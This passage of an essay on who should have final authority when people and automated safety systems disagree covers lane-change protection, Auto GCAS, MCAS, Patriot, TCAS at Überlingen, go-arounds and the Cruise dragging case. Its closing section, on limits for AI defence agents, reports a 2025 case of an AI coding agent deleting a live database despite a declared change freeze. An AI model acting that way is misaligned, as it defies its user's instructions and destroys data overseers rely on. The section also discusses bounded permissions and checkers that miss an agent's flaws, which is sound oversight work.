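The model counts each unsafe attempt that the computer stops as an accident prevented. That is generous, since the driver behind can often brake.

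If drivers attempt 100,000 lane changes and one in 1,000 is unsafe, hard protection stops 93 of the 100 unsafe ones but also blocks 1.9 percent of the 99,900 safe ones, or about 1,900. That is about 20 safe lane changes blocked for every unsafe one stopped, so the driver is right more than 95 percent of the time when the computer intervenes.

### Which mistake does more harm

A ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't rule out hard protection, because a blocked driver usually loses a few seconds, while a collision at motorway speed can kill.

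Soft protection stops 14 fewer unsafe attempts than hard protection, but it lets drivers complete good lane changes by overriding it. If they override it 90 percent of the time when the lane really is clear, soft protection allows about 1,700 good lane changes that hard protection would block. Hard protection is then better only if an unsafe lane change does more than about 122 times as much harm as a blocked good one.

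Most lane changes easily meet that condition. But a driver sometimes changes lanes to avoid a fallen load or a stationary car, and blocking her could be as harmful as letting another driver hit a van. If more than about one in 122 blocked drivers were escaping such a serious danger, soft protection would be the better design.

This depends on drivers being able to tell when the computer is wrong. If they push through 15 percent of the time whether or not the lane is clear, soft protection lets through only about 285 good lane changes and still lets through 14 unsafe ones, again about 20 to 1. Under the odds rule, such a driver's resistance is no evidence that the computer has made a mistake, so soft protection would just be a weaker version of hard protection.

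A computer with fewer false alarms would make the choice easier. If it wrongly detected a danger in 0.1 percent of safe cases instead of 2 percent, hard protection would block only about one safe lane change for each accident it prevented. Inagaki and Sheridan explain that this is hard to achieve because engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and drivers with different skills disagree about how small a gap is too small.

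### Do the errors really occur independently?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the computer's failures to detect the driver's action are unrelated to its failures to assess the traffic. They may not be, because low sun, for example, could dazzle both the camera facing the driver and the one facing the road.

The main result hardly depends on whether the errors are independent. If one function works 95 percent of the time and the other 98 percent, both work between 93 and 95 percent of the time. Independence matters more when the driver isn't changing lanes and the road is safe, because the computer then intervenes only if it wrongly infers a lane change and wrongly detects danger at the same time. Inagaki and Sheridan call the chance of this negligible if the errors are independent. Suppose the computer makes the first error 5 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the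 time. Independent errors would coincide in one case in 1,000, but errors caused by the same fault could coincide in as many as 20. An unneeded warning would annoy the driver each time, though she might never notice a stiff wheel that she wasn't turning.

In the model, the share of drivers who heed a warning is also fixed, which seems a more serious weakness. With the values above, more than 95 percent of warnings would be false, and drivers would presumably learn to ignore them. If only 30 percent of drivers heeded them, warnings would stop 28 percent of unsafe lane changes instead of 65 percent. A driver too distracted to notice a van may also be too distracted to notice a warning about it. Both problems strengthen the case for having the machine act instead of warn, but frequent false alarms also make hard protection less attractive.

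### What drivers accept

Inagaki and two colleagues ran driving-simulator experiments that compared warnings with automatic action in both situations. Inagaki and Sheridan report that warnings prevented too few accidents when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were more reluctant to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning.

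Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Drivers in the experiments disliked being blocked even though the computer never made a mistake. They would probably object more to a real system that blocked 20 good lane changes for each accident it prevented.

Regulators have also worried that drivers will stop paying attention if the car handles emergencies. Inagaki wrote in 2011 that this concern had led Japan to treat automatic braking as a way to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to avoid one. He doubted that drivers would rely on it so heavily, because emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, and a driver who left it to the car would gain no useful free time while risking her life. This argument is plausible for a driver who knows she is in an emergency, but weaker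 for one who looks at her phone a little more often because she believes the car will brake.

Inagaki also considered whether a driver could overrule automatic braking once it began, and called it unrealistic to expect the driver to notice what the car was doing, judge that it was wrong and intervene, all within a few seconds. Even if pressing a pedal cancels the braking, the driver will usually be unable to overrule the car in time.

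### Take-offs and the moment of decision

Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) uses a scale of automation with several steps between advice and full control. A computer can suggest an action, carry it out if the human approves, give the human a limited time to veto it before acting, or act and then inform the human. Inagaki argues that authority should move along this scale as the situation changes, and his clearest example is an engine failure during take-off.

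Each take-off has a decision speed, called V1. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1 but continue if it fails at or above V1, because there may no longer be enough runway left to stop.

Inagaki proved, within a mathematical model, that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, but the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because he can't tell whether the engine is faulty. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

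Suppose V1, the highest speed at which a pilot should begin to abort a takeoff, is 140 knots, and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. If a warning light comes on at 80 knots, the pilot has 15 seconds to look at the engine instruments before reaching V1. If it comes on at 136 knots, he has one second. If he then takes three seconds to decide to brake, he starts to stop at 148 knots and may run off the end of the runway. A computer that is wrong slightly more often than the pilot could still do better because it would react faster.

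Airlines nevertheless leave the decision to the pilots. One reason may be that a computer that wrongly aborted a take-off just below V1 would cause a dangerous stop. People can use the model to work out who should decide only if they know how often the computer and the pilot make such mistakes.

### Airbus and Boeing flight limits

Airliners provide the best-known examples of hard and soft protection. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus A320 do not let the pilot bank more steeply than 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or raise the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by using more force.

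The argument for hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency can pull the control all the way back and get close to the best climb the aircraft can safely make, without having to work out how hard to pull. The argument for soft limits is that nobody can foresee every emergency. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine and, as Inagaki recounts, dived 32,000 feet near San Francisco before the captain regained control at 9,500 feet. US investigators found that the aircraft experienced about 5 g, twice the normal limit on an Airbus. The force damaged the aircraft, but it landed safely.

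Defenders of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll that began the dive. One incident can't settle which design is safer overall, and both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records.

Machines can also help by completing what a pilot is trying to do. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning to pull up. The pilot immediately applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that a computer should have been able to retract them, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. The computer would have overridden an earlier command from the pilots in order to carry out their latest one. This is closer to the automatic braking that drivers accepted than to the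 blocked lane change they resisted.

### A fighter jet that waits until the last moment

Collision and terrain warnings on airliners leave the manoeuvre to the pilots. A terrain warning typically gives them 20 to 30 seconds. Fighter pilots often have much less time, and a hard turn can make them lose consciousness.

The US Air Force's F-16s have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes an F-16 student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

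Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the page is slightly older. Neither page is dated, so the total may now be higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is expanding and upgrading the system.

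These figures include only successes. A full assessment would also need to cover how often the system intervened unnecessarily and whether it ever caused harm. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in the test programme, which is somewhat reassuring. The Air Force also ranked preventing collisions third among the system's goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

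The system serves both of those goals by waiting. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki explain in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024) that the system must wait as long as possible to avoid disrupting normal flying. Ten seconds before a predicted crash, a fighter pilot may be diving deliberately and about to pull up. By the last moment, a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, waiting makes P("U"|S), the probability of a false alarm when the situation is safe, very small. A false alarm also usually does little harm, since it results in an unwanted climb.

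The designers originally let pilots override the system completely, because pilots insisted on final authority, but changed their minds after testing. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a 0.3-second override could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. To protect against brief mistaken movements, the system now locks out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, though he can pull up harder. A pilot who clearly wants to take over can still easily switch it off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

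LeClair and colleagues think small private aircraft could use similar systems, but the autopilots in these aircraft generally pull less than 2 g. At the same speed and dive angle, a 2 g recovery needs about four times as much height as a 5 g one, so the computer has to act earlier, when the pilot is more likely to have a good reason for flying low. They report that early flight tests were encouraging, partly because the computer could choose among several escape routes. They would still require a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately, and they warn that pilots often ignore or disable systems that raise too many false alarms.

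### The Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot may have the power to override a machine and still not know how to do so in time. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He pushed on the controls to descend, but he didn't follow the procedure for cancelling the climb, and the autopilot moved the tail to counteract him. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

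The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar problem, made worse because its pilots knew less about the automation. A system called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within 15 minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in all.

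The pilots could stop MCAS and raise the nose with a thumb switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS could start pushing the nose down again. To stop it for good, they had to use two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that the Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches, and Boeing's manuals for pilots had not described MCAS.

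Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly straight away. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained that Boeing's tests had not exposed this mistake because they moved the stabiliser in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor. In the real emergencies, the sensor fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to find the single cause of several alarms at low altitude while the aircraft repeatedly pitched nose-down.

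A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. Even with a third pilot in the cockpit, they took several minutes to use the cut-out switches before landing safely. So pilots could find the right response, but not reliably in the time Boeing had assumed.

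The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. They then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the stabiliser's electric motor later became active again, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

MCAS resembled soft protection in that pilots could overcome it, but they had to diagnose it first. A driver can overcome a stiff steering wheel by pushing harder in the direction she already wants to go, without knowing why it is stiff. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled that response for MCAS. The version that regulators approved in 2020 compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a possible stall, and never moves the stabiliser further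 than pilots can counteract with the column alone. Pilots can therefore resist it without diagnosing it first.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Eleven years earlier, Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned against relying on the automatic mode.

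The first case was a decision to fire, not a failed veto. On 22 March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic identification query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and launched a missile.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. They also had little else to check. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. One set of identification codes was missing from the Patriot, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United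 States. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, the radars showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Hawley, an officer at the command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order launched a missile, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer had unknowingly removed the safeguard, which left the operators only the missile's short flight in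 which to abort.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary. It reports that the command centre ordered two missiles launched after its own operators and two batteries had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Each group's report made the others more confident. If Hawley is right that interference between radars created the false track, those reports were not independent, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, so we can't tell from this case how well a deliberate veto would have worked.

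The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered why such errors were likely. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the war and mistakenly hit two friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights, so the error rate per flight was very low, but two of the eleven engagements were mistakes. A largely automatic system might suit a heavy missile attack, when most of what it detects is hostile, but almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

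Hawley agrees that operators should question the system, and notes that the Army now teaches them how. But he doubts that adding a human decision is enough, because people are bad at watching for rare errors and at quickly making sense of a confusing situation. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that without enough training, a crew that can stop an automatic system will in effect let it run by itself.

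After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistaken launch less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask. No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so nobody found out whether permission would have arrived in time.

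## Rules that settle a disagreement before it happens

The Air Force banned unauthorised Patriot launches, which settled in advance who would yield in a disagreement. A rule like this helps when there is no time to decide who is right, because the people who write it can weigh the likely mistakes months earlier.

Organisations use two opposite rules: following the machine even when a person objects, and stopping as soon as anyone objects. The reactor's managers could choose between them using figures from the earlier examples. If the operator again objects to 60 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real ones, keeping the valve shut whenever she objects saves about 11 healthy linings over the computer's 67 alarms but lets about 5 overheating reactors burst. This is better than flooding the reactor after every alarm only if a burst is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a cracked lining.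 A safety committee could work this out in an afternoon before any alarm, since the operator can't do it in seventeen seconds.

### Why one aircraft climbs and the other descends

Airliners use the first rule to avoid each other. Each carries a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders (radios that report altitude) about once a second. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots to look for it and prepare to act. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

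When both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that a datalink can carry the direction of one aircraft's manoeuvre to the other, so if one computer selects a climb, the other selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, though it doesn't matter which aircraft reverses as long as only one does.

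A pilot who doubts an advisory to climb therefore can't judge it by looking at her own aircraft alone. Climbing is right if the other crew descends and wrong if the other crew climbs, much as driving on the right is safe only where everyone else does it. If each crew independently follows its advisory with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, the aircraft move apart with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

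If both crews follow their advisories 90 percent of the time, the aircraft move apart in 82 percent of encounters. If each crew ignores its advisory and picks a direction for its own reasons, the aircraft may move apart in no more than 50 percent. Even a crew with excellent judgement about the traffic gains little from it unless the crew can also predict what the other crew will do.

Doing nothing in response to a collision-avoidance advisory is less dangerous than doing the opposite. *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 approaching head-on at the same level. If both crews had followed their advisories, each aircraft would have moved 300 feet, leaving 600 feet between them vertically. If one had stayed level, the gap would have been 300 feet, and if one had moved 300 feet the wrong way, there would have been no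 gap. The 737 pilot obeyed a controller's order to descend instead of his advisory to climb. The ATR 72, already descending as instructed, had to descend further to escape and came into conflict with a third aircraft below.

In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, an Airbus A340 and an A319 each received an advisory that contradicted its instructions from air traffic control. Both crews followed the advisories, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart.

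### The collision over Überlingen

EUROCONTROL was preparing that bulletin when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. The collision killed all 69 people on a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and both pilots of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

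Zurich was controlling both aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller was working two desks while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes ahead. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning but couldn't reach Zurich because its telephones were not working properly.

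| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft start descending. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
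| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew complies. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot objects again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either plan would probably have worked alone. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed well above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below it.

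More information from outside the window would not have resolved the disagreement. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but the BFU found that nobody could reliably judge another aircraft's height or path by eye on such a dark night. The controller also told the crew that the traffic was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, so the captain searched on the wrong side.

BFU thought the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's instruction began seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the pilot was already pushing the nose down when the advisory came. The controller's second call then ended the crew's discussion and seemed to confirm their choice. The trauma providers and hurried laypeople in the earlier experiments also tended to keep their first answer.

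The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory, but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The BFU found that international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, as they should have, but still died, because a rule for coordinating two crews works only if both know and follow it.

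### When a resolution advisory outranks a controller

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow resolution advisories whatever a controller tells them. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond immediately, even if air traffic control has instructed them otherwise, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

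The controller can obey the rule only if he knows about the TCAS advisory, and *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, explains that he won't know unless the pilot reports it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew could not report until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. The rule is useful partly because pilots don't have to wait for their report to reach the controller before they act.

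The rule has an exception for cases where following an advisory would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave priority to a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. An aircraft near its maximum altitude may also be unable to climb as fast as TCAS requires. EUROCONTROL advises crews in that position to climb a little if they can and otherwise stay level. One 737 crew gained only about 100 feet, which still helped. Another crew decided it couldn't climb, descended instead, and headed towards an aircraft that was correctly descending.

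The rule also can't help pilots near the ground. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts around airports, notes that TCAS is designed to withhold resolution advisories at low altitude, so it can't resolve a conflict on a runway. On the Tupolev, the limits were 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, they were about 300 feet up, so the pilots had no resolution advisory to follow.

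### How often pilots follow advisories

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used a year of European radar data to see whether pilots obey resolution advisories. They found 1,373 advisories in nine million flight hours, or about one every 6,600 hours. They checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the initial advisory, and again at twelve seconds if the advisory lasted that long.

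| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

Some of the poor results at eight seconds come from slow responses. According to FlightGlobal, 1,184 advisories lasted at least eight seconds and just over 1,000 lasted at least twelve. The number of correct responses therefore rose from about 450 to about 550. Excluding the shorter advisories can't raise that number, so at least a hundred aircraft must have reached the right vertical speed between the two measurements.

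Lateness explains only part of the poor compliance. About two-thirds of all advisories told pilots to level off, usually because an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards a level next to another aircraft's. These had the best compliance, at 40 percent after eight seconds, though roughly another 40 percent of responses were in the opposite direction. For advisories to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 percent, however long the advisory lasted.

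Radar measures this imperfectly. An advisory may reach the ground up to three seconds late, so a measured eight seconds can really be eleven, which makes the compliance figures look better than they would with exact timing. On the other hand, the software that tracks aircraft for controllers estimates their vertical speed and can get it wrong, especially during a sudden change. Flight data recorders would be more accurate, but airlines don't usually publish the data. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to begin tracking compliance from participating airlines' flight data in 2025.

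Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, later made minor corrections and added a second method of assessment. They also found that aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service or set to issue traffic advisories only, so it can't give their crews resolution advisories.

Radar also can't show why a pilot acted, so the radar study can't be used to count how many pilots were confused and how many deliberately overrode the machine. A pilot who climbed after an advisory to descend may have been obeying a controller, avoiding an aircraft he could see, or misreading the display. There is earlier evidence for each of these. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an A319 pilot who responded to an older advisory, "adjust vertical speed", by climbing much faster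 when he should have climbed more slowly.

Drozdowski and Michalski also could not determine how much danger the wrong responses caused. In 84 percent of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so no second crew was following a matching one. Many of the aircraft told to level off would soon have done so anyway, at a safe distance. A pilot who has met several such advisories may reasonably suspect that the next one is unnecessary, but he has no quick way to tell whether it is.

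### Letting the autopilot respond

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by controllers' and pilots' associations, asks pilots to follow every advisory and, if for any reason they decide not to follow one, never to maneuver in the opposite direction. More training may help, but a pilot might receive a resolution advisory only once in several thousand hours of flying.

Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that does this, or guides the pilots through it if they are flying by hand. With the autopilot on, the aircraft follows the advisory unless a pilot disconnects the autopilot. This resembles soft protection. IFATCA advises crews with this function to leave the autopilot connected and watch what it does.

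SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, tested automatic responses to collision-avoidance advisories in computer simulations in 2011, before others adopted the idea, and described the results in *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*. Automatic responses made collisions less likely if they began within four seconds, whether half or all of the aircraft carried TCAS. The researchers also tried issuing the first advisory three seconds later, with the autopilot responding two seconds after the advisory. This reduced disruption to air traffic control and made the advisories more acceptable to pilots. A faster response lets the machine wait longer before interrupting, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system does.

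These results depend on models of pilots, aircraft and encounters, so they can't show how often real crews would disconnect the autopilot. But they suggest that much of the safety lost to slow and inaccurate flying can be recovered without asking pilots to evaluate anything.

### False advisories near Washington

Following the machine is a worse idea when it is wrong about many aircraft at once. In the first week of March 2025, a month after the fatal collision near Washington, crews approaching the same airport received collision alerts for aircraft that weren't there. In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) counted ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away. One crew reported an alert at about 1,200 feet, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. At a normal rate of descent,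 that is less than two minutes from landing.

According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the false alerts to Secret Service anti-drone equipment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns That Led to Fatal* reports that the FAA's acting head agreed at a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing equipment on the frequencies TCAS uses. The FAA had warned them not to. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's headline.

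No collision resulted, and a crew that abandoned a landing because of a false advisory lost some time and fuel. IATA recommends going around if TCAS tells a crew to climb when the aircraft is set up to land. This is sensible even if the advisory is doubtful, because an unnecessary go-around is far less harmful than ignoring a real advisory.

The harm could have been greater, though. An unexpected climb can take an aircraft towards real traffic, and several crews might make one within minutes of each other in some of the most complex airspace in the United States. A phantom aircraft also has no crew to make the complementary manoeuvre, so the coordination argument for following advisories doesn't apply. But the pilots couldn't know that the aircraft in their advisory was a phantom. If they had started ignoring advisories near Washington, they would have been unprotected against a real aircraft.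 The right fix was for people on the ground to switch off the interference.

### Stopping when anyone objects

A go-around is a safe default, an action that is acceptable whichever side of a disagreement is right. Many airlines let either pilot call for one, and the pilot who is flying must then carry it out without discussion. The crew avoids an accident if the approach was unsafe, and lands perhaps fifteen minutes later if it was fine.

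Because of the odds rule, nobody needs to evaluate a go-around call before acting on it. Suppose that landing from an unsafe approach does, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as a needless go-around. Going around is then the better choice if even one call in 1,000 is right. A first officer's vague feeling that something is wrong is probably right more often than that, so the captain gains nothing by asking for reasons.

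Stop-work authority applies the same idea to oil rigs, building sites and factories. Any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe, and the employer promises not to punish anyone whose concern turns out to be wrong. In Toyota's factories, a worker can pull a cord beside the assembly line to call a team leader for help. They have a minute or so to assess and solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. If they haven't solved it by then, the line stops automatically.

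The two-challenge rule puts a similar short delay before an override. In a cockpit, a pilot who raises a concern twice without an adequate answer takes the controls. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme for hospital teams, teaches staff to voice a safety concern at least twice and then go to a supervisor or take stronger action. The delay gives the colleague a chance to point out something the objector missed, but the colleague can't prevent the override by staying silent.

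At Überlingen, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb and then questioned the descent, both about 30 seconds before the collision. A two-challenge rule could have given the crew a reason to reconsider while there was still time to climb. But the copilot was sitting behind the pilots, had no official role on the flight and couldn't reach the controls. The captain also answered him that the controller was guiding them down, which a captain might consider an adequate answer. The simpler rule, that crews follow TCAS over the controller, would have settled the question without either challenge.

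In practice, people more often fail to stop when they should than stop when they don't need to. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that crews abandon only about 3 percent of approaches that fail their airline's stability standards. Most of the approaches they continue end in safe landings, which probably teaches crews that the standards are too strict. Abandoning an approach isn't completely safe either. Blajev and Curtis also report that about one in ten go-arounds leads to a potentially hazardous outcome, such as flying too fast for the flap setting. Airlines therefore need to train crews to do them well.

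Too many needless stops would also weaken the rule. One go-around causes little trouble, but if every third aircraft made one, aircraft low on fuel would be queuing to land. Managers can deal with this by finding out why people keep objecting. Demanding proof before each stop would bring back the evaluation the rule was meant to avoid.

### When stopping is dangerous

Chest compressions keep some blood moving during a resuscitation. Stopping them can kill the patient, so guidelines limit pauses to less than about ten seconds. If every objection halted treatment until the team agreed, a mistaken one would do serious harm.

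Sometimes the safe default is to act. The American Heart Association advises bystanders to begin compressions on someone they think is in cardiac arrest, because compressions rarely do serious harm to a person whose heart is beating. The same reasoning supports continuing compressions while a colleague checks a doubtful monitor reading.

Teams can also stop one step without stopping the rest. If a nurse shouts that someone is still touching the patient, the team should hold the electric shock for a second or two, whether or not she is right. But neither "follow the machine" nor "stop" is safe when the team disagrees about giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who might have a clot in the lungs or might be bleeding internally. The hospital can still choose a rule in advance, but it has to base it on how often each side is right, as the reactor's managers did.

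A default that looks safe to its designers can also turn out to be unsafe. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

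Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had made this the car's default, but it was safe only after some kinds of collision. According to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the firm Exponent, the car wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Nobody was inside to object, and anyone watching remotely had too little time to do so. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

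Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a collision. That default is better when someone may be under the car, but worse on a railway crossing. The car needs some knowledge of its surroundings to choose between stopping and moving, so a safe default reduces the need for evaluation but doesn't always remove it.

### Limits authorised in advance

AI agents raise the same problem when they defend computer networks, because an attacker can copy a company's data before a person has read the first alert. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person authorise an "action envelope" beforehand, which specifies what the agent may do without asking and within what limits. Every action inside the envelope should be reversible soon enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. The agent must wait for approval before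 taking any other action, even if the delay means it can't act in time.

For example, an agent might place a block on a suspicious internet address that expires automatically after ten minutes. If the address belonged to a customer, the customer would lose access for those ten minutes. Ghanem would let an agent disconnect a live server without a person's approval only if the company had tested an automatic way to restore it. The agent could never loosen its own limits. People could halt it and would check a sample of its actions afterwards.

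Ghanem puts particular weight on reversibility because it limits the harm an error does. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. Afterwards, the vendor separated test data from live data and improved the ways to undo changes.

An automatic check that replaces human approval has to catch the agent's mistakes. Ghanem suggests measuring this with ρ, the rate at which the checker misses the agent's own flaws divided by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 10 percent of flaws from elsewhere but 30 percent of this agent's, ρ is 3, and a company that relied on the 10 percent figure would let through three times as many of the agent's flaws as it expected. Two models with similar training may well miss the same flaws, so Ghanem prefers conventional software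 tests and mathematical proofs where they can cover the problem.

The proposal is a framework and includes no experiment. Ghanem predicts that checking a sample of actions within firm limits will catch more errors than asking a person to approve a large number of requests, and describes how to test this. The prediction is plausible because people quickly stop reading approval requests, but nobody has yet confirmed it for the complete arrangement.

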